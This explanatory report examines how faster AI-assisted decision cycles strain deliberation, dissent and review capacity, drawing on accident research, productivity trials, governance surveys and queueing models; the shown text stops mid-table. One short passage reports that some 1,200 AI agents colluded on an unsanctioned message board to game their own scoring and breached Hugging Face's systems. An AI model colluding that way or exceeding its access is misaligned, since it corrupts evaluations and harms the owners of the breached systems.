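# How faster AI-assisted decision cycles affect deliberation, dissent and error detection in organisations

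## What a decision cycle is and how accident research explains the effect of speed

A decision cycle is the series of steps an organisation goes through to make a decision and see its result. Someone notices a matter, people gather evidence, form options and discuss them, a person with authority approves one, the organisation acts, and later it learns how the choice turned out. Decision tempo is the pace of these cycles, measured by how many decisions the organisation makes in a given time and how long each one takes. Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the tempo of much office work, because software can now read files, draft proposals and carry out instructions in minutes. It has been much less help to the people who have to think about a proposal, object to it or check it. Research on reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, most of it older than today's AI, examines a similar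 problem, in which events move faster than people can understand them.

### The steps of one decision, and which of them AI shortens

For example, a buyer at a manufacturer notices that the firm's valve supplier has delivered late three times. She collects prices, accounts, safety certificates and references from other suppliers, and shortlists two. Engineering argues for the better valve and finance for the cheaper one. The head of purchasing signs off on the choice, and the firm places its order. About six months later, it finds out whether the valves leak.

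Few real decisions follow such a straight sequence. Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976) studied 25 decisions in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*. Mintzberg's model of the process, reproduced in Nickols's *Strategic Decision Making* (2015), includes bargaining as a step and allows for interruptions, such as a new option appearing late. The model ends at authorisation, but the cycle should also include acting and learning the result, since a bad choice often becomes apparent only at those stages.

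AI can gather information and write drafts quickly, and it can place the order. Discussion and approval are harder for it to speed up, for reasons explained in *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026). A task is technically difficult if it is hard even for someone who has the information, the goal and the authority to act. It is organisationally difficult if the information sits in another department, the decision belongs to somebody else, or the people involved want different things. In the paper's example, which would also fit the valve factory, a production engineer needs facts from the design department, finance's approval to buy parts, and a manager's final word. A more capable model does not by itself supply any of these. Test scores also provide little evidence of how well AI handles organisational difficulty, since only 118 of the 522 prominent AI benchmarks examined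 in the paper claim to cover any organisational condition.

Field evidence shows a similar pattern, though it comes from older AI tools. Microsoft ran an experiment between September 2023 and October 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received its AI assistant in their email, document and meeting software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a saving of 31 per cent, and probably finished documents 5 to 25 per cent faster. Their time in meetings did not change significantly. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that workers used the assistant most often to summarise meetings, which suggests that they may have moved more work into meetings once meetings became more useful. The median participant worked in a team where only about one close colleague in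 eight had the tool, so the experiment could not show what happens when a whole department reorganises around AI. Today's systems would surely save more time on documents, but the tendency for people to change the work they can change alone is more likely to last.

A firm can also speed up discussion and approval by handing them to software, which removes the human steps that lagged behind the others. AI agents already coordinate with each other quickly. Barres and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which some 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to try to game their own scoring, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the process.

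### Uneven acceleration

Suppose the valve decision used to take twenty working days: eight for evidence and drafting, ten for discussion and approval, and two for placing the order. AI cuts the eight days to one and the two days to a few minutes. The cycle now takes about eleven days, and the share spent on discussion and approval rises from half to about nine-tenths. A manager who wants to save much more time would have to shorten discussion and approval.

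*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on what would follow if AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade, applies the argument to society as a whole. If technology speeds up while human thought, conversation and learning keep their old pace, people have less time to understand each development and are under more pressure to act on it. Speeding up everything equally would only make the same events happen sooner. The essay compares the uneven case to living through the century from 1925 to 2025, with all its inventions, while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. If the Cuban missile crisis had been compressed tenfold, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made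 within twenty-four hours would have been different and much riskier.

Institutions also have fixed timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. The essay gives this as a possible reason why a key meeting on a Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

The argument is about relative speeds, so its strength depends on whether events outside the organisation can wait for the slower steps. If AI drafts the valve file in an hour, the file can still sit on a desk for a week without necessarily causing harm. The slow steps suffer when there is pressure to shorten them, such as from a rival who signs first, a pile of finished drafts or a manager who measures turnaround. AI can also help people understand a matter sooner. According to the essay, very capable AI advisers might help a great deal, but good decisions would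 still have to wait for people to think and for institutional schedules.

### What speed can damage

Deliberation is weighing evidence and alternatives, alone or in a group, before committing to a choice. Dissent is stating disagreement or doubt to people who can still change the decision, so an engineer who first voices her doubts about the valve when the firm can no longer back out has not dissented in this sense. Error detection is noticing that a decision, or the information behind it, is wrong. It may come early, when finance spots an expired certificate, or late, when the valves leak. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or rely on the absence of a warning, without enough checking. The buyer shows it if she rejects a supplier merely because the software flagged it, or accepts one merely because it did not. Experimenters test for it by giving people AI advice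 that is sometimes wrong.

"Speed" can mean three changes, and each does its own kind of harm.

A shorter decision cycle leaves less time between noticing a matter and acting on it. If a file used to sit in an inbox for nine days and now sits there for one, people still have as much time to think about it, and the firm learns sooner whether it chose well. But the firm may lose whatever used to happen during the wait, most likely dissent from people not directly involved in the decision. For example, a colleague might have come back from leave, read the file and remembered why the firm dropped that supplier years ago.

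Making more decisions per day weakens error detection by using up review capacity, the number of decisions people can check properly in a given time. A head of purchasing who can check four files a day but receives twenty must delay the other sixteen or approve them unchecked. A firm that decides faster also makes more decisions before it sees the results of earlier ones. If a bad selection rule leads it to choose suppliers whose valves fail after six months, it will have approved twelve suppliers by then at two a month, or 120 at twenty a month.

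A tighter deadline leaves less time to think about a decision, even if the organisation makes only one that year. It harms deliberation most directly, because people have time to consider fewer alternatives and find it hard to reject a machine's ready recommendation. Tight deadlines therefore need different remedies from heavy workloads. Adding reviewers does little for a committee that must answer by noon, and allowing an extra day for each file does not help a reviewer whose queue grows faster than she can read.

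### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it as a book in 1984. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures and operators are never perfect. Designers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way no one foresaw and defeat the safeguards.

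Two properties make a system prone to this. The first is complex interaction, in which parts share connections and feed back on one another, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. The second is tight coupling, in which one step triggers the next with little slack or time to intervene. The order of steps is fixed, only one method will work, and nobody can pause the process. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on the book from a US government patient-safety site, describes such a process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it starts. When a system has both properties, its failures are hard to understand and operators have little time to work them out. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

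At Three Mile Island four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any of them separately. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by doing what their training prescribed. Over half the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone had not arrived about two hours into the accident and seen what the others had missed. Detecting the error depended on a newcomer's view of the problem and on there being enough time for that person to arrive.

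The valve purchase is loosely coupled as long as a phone call can cancel the order. If the firm lets software approve the supplier, place the order, end the old contract and reschedule the production line within a minute, its business becomes no more hazardous, but it moves towards the tightly coupled side of Perrow's chart. Automated trading, where orders follow one another faster than anyone can read, is already on that side.

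Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should make decisions in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central control, because responses must be quick and only people at the top can see the whole system. But only the people close to the work can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, so complexity requires local control. Perrow found no clear solution short of an expensive redesign.

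The theory covers fewer accidents than its fame suggests. *Accidents, Normal* does not count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as normal accidents, because large, avoidable mistakes caused all of them. Most offices may have more use for its account of ordinary accidents, in which pressure to produce causes more small failures and gives them more chances to combine.

### High-reliability organisations

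In the mid-1980s a group at Berkeley around the political scientist Todd La Porte noticed that some hazardous organisations did far better than expected. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the first ones they studied: the US air traffic control system, the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, and two Navy aircraft carriers. A high-reliability organisation does hazardous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. Some work very fast. On a carrier, an aircraft takes off or lands every 48 to 60 seconds, and according to PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019) everyone on board has the authority and the duty to adjust operations to keep them safe.

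The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe five habits that such organisations share:

- Preoccupation with failure. People look for small signs of trouble, and read a near miss as a warning and never as proof that the safeguards work.
- Reluctance to simplify. They distrust the first explanation and look for underlying causes.
- Sensitivity to operations. They keep track of what is happening around them now, beyond their own task.
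- Commitment to resilience. They assume that something will go wrong and practise responding to it.
- Deference to expertise. In an emergency the person who knows most about the situation leads, whatever their rank, and everyone is free to raise a concern.

Most of these habits take time, which a manager looking for savings could easily mistake for waste. There is little evidence that adopting them makes an organisation safer. According to PSNet, few studies report any effect on patient safety. One Canadian health system recorded fewer falls, pressure injuries and infections a year after it began adopting them, which is encouraging but proves little on its own.

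### What the two schools dispute

Researchers disagree over whether good organisation can make up for complexity and tight coupling. Perrow held that in some systems it cannot, however hard people try, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous ones. The Berkeley group pointed to organisations that seemed to run such systems safely. Scott Sagan studied near misses involving US nuclear weapons and argued in 1993 that they fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte denied that the two theories competed, but Perrow maintained that they did.

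Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a long list of near misses can show either how lucky an organisation was or how well its defences held. They also fault Perrow for sorting whole industries by loose definitions. His chart places nuclear weapons in the most dangerous corner, though none has ever gone off by accident, and places mining low, though it has always been dangerous. Perrow had admitted that the sorting might be partly circular, because he might have inferred an industry's coupling from its accidents.

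Their criticism of the Berkeley group bears more directly on speed. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it does harm. Aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the researchers visited, can delay or divert an aircraft. On this reading, the famous examples combined a high tempo with a good deal of slack, so they offer little guidance to an organisation that has speeded up by removing its slack.

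They also did not face the pressures of an ordinary firm, since most were public bodies and none was racing a rival to market. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that safety was the only goal of most of them, or their main reason for existing, so putting it first was easy. A peacetime carrier can cancel flying in bad weather and lose little, whereas a company that cancels a product launch loses money. The Berkeley group also chose its cases for their reliability and did not compare them with organisations that had failed, so the five habits may be common among organisations that later had disasters. The habits may still be useful, but these studies do not show that they would survive competition.

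There is some evidence that safe practice erodes under pressure. Sociologists call it the normalisation of deviance when people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and breaking the rule becomes normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found this drift in all five industries. The paper argues that the same drift is now happening in AI development.

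Drift could also reconcile the two schools. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises a proposal by Shrivastava and colleagues that each theory describes a different period in an organisation's life. People contain most incidents while they keep up good habits. Over the years, local practice departs from written procedure, usually for efficiency and usually without harm. Then an emergency demands close coordination that people can no longer provide. The valve firm would follow this course if its reviewers stopped opening files because the AI had been right for a year, and then received a case it got wrong.

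The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) applied this research to AI in a short paper, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that people and AI must form a high-reliability organisation, with software that checks for anomalies and near misses and passes problems to the right human. He also wanted AI to monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, with the power to halt operations. That proposal was speculative, and it carries a risk, since a team that trusts the monitor may assume that all is well when it raises no alarm.

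More practically, Dietterich advised keeping AI out of settings where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also got 2,451 false alarms, so about nine in ten alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could tolerate this error rate if staff checked every alarm. An officer whose body camera runs the same software has no time to check an alarm when facing someone who may be armed.

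## Measuring what AI has sped up and how much people can still check

An organisation can find out what AI has sped up by comparing how long each step of its decisions took before AI with how long it takes now. It also needs to know how much work its people can review, so that it can tell whether anyone is still checking the extra work. Ordinary records can supply most of these figures, and they are more reliable than memory, as experiments with programmers have shown.

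### Timing each step

The simplest method is to note when each step ends. For the valve purchase, the firm would record the dates when the buyer noticed the late deliveries, completed her file, heard the last objection from engineering or finance, got the signature, placed the order and learned whether the valves leaked. A firm can usually recover most of these dates from its email and purchasing software, even for decisions it made before it had AI.

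Each step has an elapsed time, which includes waiting, and a working time, which is only what someone spends on it. If a file sits for nine days before a forty-minute review, the elapsed time is about nine days and the working time is forty minutes. If the elapsed time falls to one day, only the working time shows whether the firm has cut the waiting or the checking.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because AI changes the mix of work. Once a purchase file takes minutes to write, staff will write files for small purchases they used to settle by phone, and the average time per file will fall even if a decision about a valve takes as long as ever. The firm should compare decisions of the same kind or, better, randomly assign which files may use AI over the same few months. It should also count time spent correcting a bad draft as drafting time, since the error arose at that step.

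An organisation can measure review capacity by listing what a reviewer has to check and timing someone who does all of it without hurrying. If a full check takes forty minutes and the head of purchasing has two hours and forty minutes a day for reviews, she can check four files a day. If the log shows that she signed twenty yesterday, she spent an average of at most eight minutes on each.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

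In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Their tasks had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI. Rohde (2026) points out in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major repairs. Perhaps they remembered the typing AI saved them better than the time they spent reading and repairing its suggestions.

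That slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. In August of that year, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that with AI the returning developers took 18 per cent less time and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

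METR thinks AI saved more time than the experiment measured, because the developers and tasks it would have helped most were missing from the experiment. Some developers would not join if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Some who used AI agents could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

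An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), finds an overall speedup of about 6 per cent, ranging from 5 to 25 per cent depending on the context. The overall estimate rises to 20 per cent under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers. A firm that lets staff choose which files go into its own trial will have the same problem with missing tasks. It would do better to sample the files itself or to assign everyone the same tasks, which is one of the designs METR is now considering.

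Estimating time savings from logs of AI use takes fewer resources, but it tends to overstate them. In a prototype described by METR (2026), an AI model read 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff had done with a coding agent in January 2026, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff had actually spent. The researcher considers these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was much lower.

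Part of the gap arises because people choose to do less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people's median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken her far longer to build by hand, but her project hardly needed it.

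Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial, with different participants, was recording a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

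Coding agents have improved a good deal since these studies, and a trial today would very likely find larger time savings. But the reasons for distrusting people's estimates still apply. METR advises companies to ask about value rather than speed, and preferably to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers themselves.

### AI-written code and the people who check it

Programmers leave unusually good records because their tools log who changed what and when. They also had capable AI before most other professions. This makes software the best place to see what happens to checking when drafting gets faster.

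The share of code written by AI varies widely. In February 2026 METR put the share of changes on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, that came from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code at about 4 per cent. The share for all AI tools must have been higher. Rohde cites Anthropic's statement that AI had written about 90 per cent of Claude Code's own code.

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Before a change goes into use, an automatic process called a build assembles the program and tests it. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the share of builds that succeed has fallen to 70.8 per cent, the lowest in five years, and that less of the code now reaches users even though programmers have more of it than ever. A failed build has the benefit of catching an error early, but somebody has to find the cause and repair it, and the queue for the build grows longer.

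A change can also build successfully and still contain errors. Rohde describes changes that do what the programmer asked and pass the nearby tests, but break something elsewhere, such as compatibility with older versions. Participants in METR's first trial complained of this. The tests miss such errors because nobody wrote the requirement down, so the firm depends on a reviewer who remembers it. Rohde synthesises other people's research and reports no new measurements, but identifies the part of review that is hardest to automate.

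The best-known research on failures after release comes from DORA, a long-running programme that surveys software teams. According to Rohde, DORA regards AI as an amplifier that may benefit teams with strong engineering discipline but may only speed up the existing problems of weaker ones. Rohde also reports that industry studies find teams completing more work, but with bottlenecks in checking it and less stable software where oversight has not kept pace. This fits the uneven acceleration in the valve example. An industry average is therefore a poor guide to any one team, which has to look at its own failed releases.

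If a team has ten hours a day to review code and produces twenty changes a day, each change gets half an hour. If its programmers work three times as fast, as METR's median respondent believed, the same ten hours must cover sixty changes, and each gets ten minutes. Automatic tests can do some of the checking, and some developers in METR's second experiment said that the amount of testing and documentation differed when they used AI. If AI leads them to write more tests, reviewers might need less time. The team can find out by logging how long each change waited, how long someone spent reading it, whether the build passed first time and whether the release later failed.

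Measurement should follow the work through to the result, because AI can hide differences in skill at the drafting stage. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI on tasks outside their expertise. They brainstormed as well as the experts, but those whose skills were furthest from the subject performed 13 per cent worse when they carried out the task.

### Firms that skip the check

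A firm that produces more than it can review has to add reviewers, let work wait, or check some of it less. Surveys suggest that many firms have deployed AI systems with less checking. In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of senior AI executives and concluded that companies were deploying autonomous AI faster than their controls could keep up. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47 per cent of AI decision-makers in the survey knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

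EY questioned 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued at more than a billion dollars, according to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* by the governance adviser Mark Neely (2026). The 47 per cent stands for about 95 people, or about 86 if it covers only the companies that were piloting or using AI agents. Neely's wording does not make clear which group it covers. Even if the 202 had been chosen at random, the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower. Respondents reported whether a bypass had ever happened, so a company that did it once counts the same as one that does it every week.

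Of the companies, 98 per cent had a formal AI policy, but 26 per cent could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. Neely also reports that 36 per cent had suffered an AI incident with material harm, though these figures do not link the incidents to the bypassed reviews. Among companies that put AI systems through a formal assurance review, 92 per cent found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells assurance services, so it has an interest in that result. Still, a firm that skips such a review to meet a deadline loses a check that could have changed its decision.

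In an earlier poll, EY (2026) found that 85 per cent of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive AI vetting". CIO Dive reported this as putting speed ahead of AI governance, which is a stronger claim, because a leader could sensibly decline to vet everything exhaustively and still check the riskiest uses with care. The poll also found that 52 per cent of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight, which is harder to excuse.

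EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, a compliance software company, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. Any check that finds a fault will delay something, so this figure does not show whether the delays were worthwhile.

Many firms could not make the measurements described above. ESG Dive reports that 70 per cent of the 2,000 technology executives in an IBM survey said their teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track. An EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 business and government leaders found that 41 per cent let AI agents make or approve material decisions, while only 6 per cent could monitor most or all of their agents, detect faults and recover from them (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls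 With Reported Savings*, 2026).

### How a review queue grows

Even a firm that never skips a review can be surprised by how quickly work piles up. Take one reviewer who needs six minutes per item on average and so can check ten an hour. Suppose that items arrive at random around a steady average, that review times vary widely, with many short ones and a few very long ones, and that she takes items in order and never hurries. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, then gives a simple formula (for what it calls an M/M/1 queue):

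Average hours to clear an item = 1 ÷ (items she can check per hour − items arriving per hour)

| Items arriving per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to clear an item | Average number on her desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 15 minutes | 1.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.8 | 98% | 5 hours | 49 |

When the number of items arriving rises by half, from six an hour to nine, each item takes four times as long to clear. A further rise to 9.8 an hour multiplies that time by five. At ten or more, the average never settles, and the backlog grows for as long as the items keep coming. The wait was short at six an hour because four-tenths of her time was free.

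Suppose AI triples the original flow to 18 items an hour and the manager still wants each item back in 15 minutes. By the same formula, she would need to be able to check 22 an hour, which means cutting the average review from 6 minutes to 2.7. If reviews still took six minutes and a second reviewer shared the queue, items would take about 32 minutes on average. With three reviewers, they would take about 8 minutes.

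The figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly six minutes, the five hours at 9.8 items would shrink to about two and a half. The figures are also long-run averages. A queue that starts empty takes weeks of work to reach the five-hour average, so a reviewer who clears her queue every evening would never reach it. But AI agents may deliver work in large batches, which causes longer waits than random arrivals do.

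### When a backlog feeds itself

The reviewer in this example works equally well whether two items are waiting or fifty. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) presents a mathematical model of what happens when a growing backlog does affect how well people work. It draws on accounts of disasters in which many small problems had piled up on the people in charge, including the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife and the 1988 disaster in which the warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

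The model deals with interruptions, meaning unexpected events that stop people from completing what they were doing. Each one counts for as many units as the mental steps needed to resolve it, so a plane with engine trouble counts for more than a routine arrival. The model works in four steps:

1. Unresolved interruptions accumulate. The number pending at time t is the number pending at the start, plus all arrivals since then, minus all those resolved correctly: Pending(t) = Pending(t₀) + ∫ (arrival rate − net resolution rate) ds, taken from t₀ to t.
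2. The backlog sets the pace people feel they need. Desired resolution rate = pending ÷ desired resolution time. With 20 pending and one minute to clear them, the desired rate is 20 a minute.
3. Stress is that pace relative to the normal one. Stress = desired resolution rate ÷ normal resolution rate. The normal rate in the model is 10 a minute, so stress here is 2.
4. Stress changes how fast people really work. Net resolution rate = normal resolution rate × an effect of stress, which follows an inverted U. Some stress makes people resolve more, but too much makes them resolve less.

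On the rising side of the curve, a burst of interruptions raises stress, which makes people work faster and clear the backlog. On the falling side, extra stress slows people down, but they may still recover if they resolve interruptions faster than new ones arrive. The tipping point comes when stress has pushed the resolution rate down to the arrival rate. Beyond it, the backlog grows, which adds stress and slows people further until performance collapses.

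Rudolph and Repenning tested the model with one-minute bursts of extra arrivals. When arrivals rose by 100 per cent, the system absorbed the burst and returned to normal. When they rose by 120 per cent, it seemed to keep up for a few minutes but then collapsed, long after arrivals had returned to their usual rate. In the ordinary queue described above, a reviewer with spare capacity always catches up after a burst, however large.

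Interruptions that arrive unevenly are dangerous for the same reason. At an average of 10 interruptions a minute, the simulated system survived when the standard deviation was 1, but when it was 2 the system coped for more than fifty minutes and then failed within a few. The risk also grows as people get busier. As the average arrival rate approaches the most that people can handle, the normal operating point and the tipping point move closer together, until the smallest disturbance is enough to cause failure. An organisation that uses AI to fill every spare hour of its reviewers' time is increasing this risk.

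The weakest part of the model is the inverted U, known as the Yerkes-Dodson law. It comes from a 1908 experiment in which mice ran a maze under electric shocks of different strengths. Critics doubt that the result holds in other settings, and say psychologists have applied it to so many things, from anxiety to motivation, that its terms have become vague. Rudolph and Repenning reply that studies that fail to find the curve often examine stress lasting weeks or months, while studies of tasks under severe time pressure tend to support it. Their reply is reasonable for a cockpit, but it gives less support for applying the curve to an office backlog that builds up over a quarter.

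The tipping point requires only that unresolved work accumulates and that a large enough backlog eventually makes people worse at clearing it. The danger would remain even if the rest of the curve were wrong and moderate stress did not improve performance. Rudolph and Repenning argue that more staff, better teamwork and sensible filtering of incoming problems move the tipping point further away but do not remove it.

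Their advice for people close to the tipping point goes against much of the safety literature, which tells people in trouble to step back and question their assumptions. The backlog grows while people do this, so stepping back can cause the collapse it is meant to prevent. They recommend following simple rules that people worked out beforehand, when they had time to think. Climbing teams on Everest, for example, set an hour at which everyone must turn back, whether or not they have reached the summit, because nobody at that altitude can be trusted to judge well whether to continue.

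The other remedy is to shed work. One night an aircraft carrier had five planes on their final approach, three of them with mechanical trouble, and controllers eventually sent the worst one to an airfield ashore. The plane ran out of fuel, and the crew ejected safely. The Navy lost an aircraft worth at least $38 million, but the others landed without incident, and Rudolph and Repenning think the decision may have prevented something worse. A firm with a backlog of AI drafts loses far less by shedding work. It can decide in advance that the software will stop producing drafts once, say, thirty are waiting.

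Rudolph and Repenning also suggest a warning sign. As the backlog rises, people at first resolve more items, but then they resolve fewer while it is still rising. The two researchers offered this as a pattern for others to test. Their model is a simulation built from case studies and earlier experiments, and its thresholds of 100 and 120 per cent have no meaning for a real office.

The model covers only familiar problems, for which people already know the right response. This limit matters particularly for AI-assisted work, because a reviewer facing an error she has never seen before may need the kind of pause that is harmful in the model. The authors concede that most real crises involve both unfamiliar problems and too many familiar ones.

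The model also assumes that people notice their errors at once, so a badly handled item stays in the backlog until someone gets it right. In an office, however, a wrongly approved file leaves the queue. If tired reviewers approve files without checking them properly, the backlog will shrink, approvals will rise, and the warning sign will never appear. To notice the decline in checking, the firm has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for instance by planting known errors in the files.

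## Choosing which decisions can be made fast

A firm with more AI drafts than its reviewers can check has to choose which ones may go through quickly. Research on company leaders found that some fast firms also decided carefully, so it only partly supports many managers' assumption that they must choose between a good decision and a fast one.

### How the fast firms decided

In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competitors were changing quickly. Her team interviewed each chief executive and the executives directly below, and traced ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as calling a meeting, to the commitment to act. Four firms took six weeks to four months, and the other four took six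 to eighteen months.

The fast firms in this study used more information than the slow ones, although earlier researchers had suggested that leaders decide quickly by using little information, considering few options and keeping power in a few hands. The fast firms preferred current figures to forecasts. Executives at Zap, a fast firm, looked at new orders every day, while those at Omicron, a slow one, spent about six months forecasting technical trends (the firms' names are invented).

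The fast firms also compared several options at once. When Zap was running short of cash, it negotiated with several possible partners and also considered bank loans, venture capital and a share sale. Its first-choice partner withdrew, so it signed with the second. Presidential, a slow firm, spent nine months on a single product option. When that collapsed, it needed another five months to find a replacement.

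Chief executives of fast firms consulted the whole team but relied most on one or two very experienced colleagues. Concentrating power did not make firms faster. Alpha's autocratic chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year, and then the whole team opposed it.

Fast teams disagreed about as much as slow teams, but they had a way to end a disagreement, which one executive called "consensus with qualification". Everyone tries to agree, and if they cannot, the chief executive decides, often with the executive whose area is affected. At Presidential, which had no such rule, executives argued for a year, until several opponents of the proposal had left the firm.

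AI could help a firm copy some of these practices, since it can keep figures current and draft several options in an afternoon. It would have done little for Presidential, which already had a proposal but could not settle an argument about it.

Slow firms sometimes also made hasty choices. Under pressure from the board, Omicron's chief executive picked a strategy that nobody else in the firm had discussed. A decision can therefore take months and still involve very little deliberation.

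The fast firms did better afterwards. Sales grew at all four, while one of the slow firms went bankrupt. Eisenhardt calls this evidence "tenuous", because many things besides speed affect a firm's results. Eight firms are too few to separate speed from good management, and a firm in trouble may decide slowly because its leaders disagree about how to save it. The executives also described events from memory, although colleagues at the same firm usually agreed on when a decision began and ended. Even the fastest decision took six weeks, so the study offers little evidence about approving a purchase in ten minutes.

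### The speed trap

The firms Eisenhardt studied had to hurry because their market moved quickly, but a firm can also create its own need to hurry. *The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002), a 19-month study of an internet start-up, found that the firm's past emphasis on speed made it need to act even faster. This cycle ended in bankruptcy, according to a summary in *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020).

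The valve firm could fall into a similar trap. Suppose AI speeds up its purchasing, and the firm uses the time saved to promise customers delivery in four weeks instead of eight. Its buyers have less time to choose suppliers, choose some of them badly, and have to find replacements in a hurry to keep the promise. By then the deadline is real, but the firm set it. Before dropping a check to meet a deadline, a manager should find out who set the deadline and what would happen if it were moved.

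One failed start-up cannot show how common the trap is, and many cautious start-ups fail too. But Perlow and colleagues had an advantage over researchers who rely on interviews, because they could watch decisions being made before anyone knew the outcomes.

### When speed helps

Shepherd and colleagues summarise larger studies, which have produced conflicting results. Judge and Miller (1991) found that faster firms performed better in fast-changing industries but not in slow-changing ones. Baum and Wally (2003) linked speed to growth and profit. But Forbes (2005) found that new firms that decided fast were less likely to survive.

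Shepherd and colleagues thought the difference might depend on how forgiving the market was. They surveyed 117 British firms with between 50 and 489 employees about one recent major decision each. One senior manager rated how quickly the firm had decided and described its market. A second rated the quality of the decision, so that one person's opinion could not influence both the speed and quality ratings.

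Speed alone explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in decision quality. Its effect depended on how quickly the market was changing and whether the market offered room to grow or was so hostile that one mistake could ruin a firm.

| Market | Effect of deciding faster |
|---|---|
| Changing and generous | Better decisions |
| Changing and hostile | Worse decisions |
| Stable, whether generous or hostile | No clear effect |

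Shepherd and colleagues explain this partly by whether a firm can correct its mistakes. A firm in a generous market has the money and time to try again, while a firm in a hostile market may have neither, and rivals can copy its good ideas and learn from its bad ones. The survey did not measure corrections, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

The survey also shares some weaknesses with Eisenhardt's interviews. Managers described decisions whose results they already knew, and each firm answered at only one point in time. A manager may well remember a failed decision as rushed. Using two informants reduces this problem but does not remove it, since both knew the outcome.

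### Five tests for sorting decisions

These studies deal with a few large decisions, while AI mostly speeds up many small ones. The same reasoning about mistakes still helps to identify which small decisions can be made fast. The table applies five tests to the valve firm's purchases.

| Test | Decide fast | Take time |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | A phone call cancels the order | The contract runs for five years |
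| Size of loss | A box of washers | Valves for every production line |
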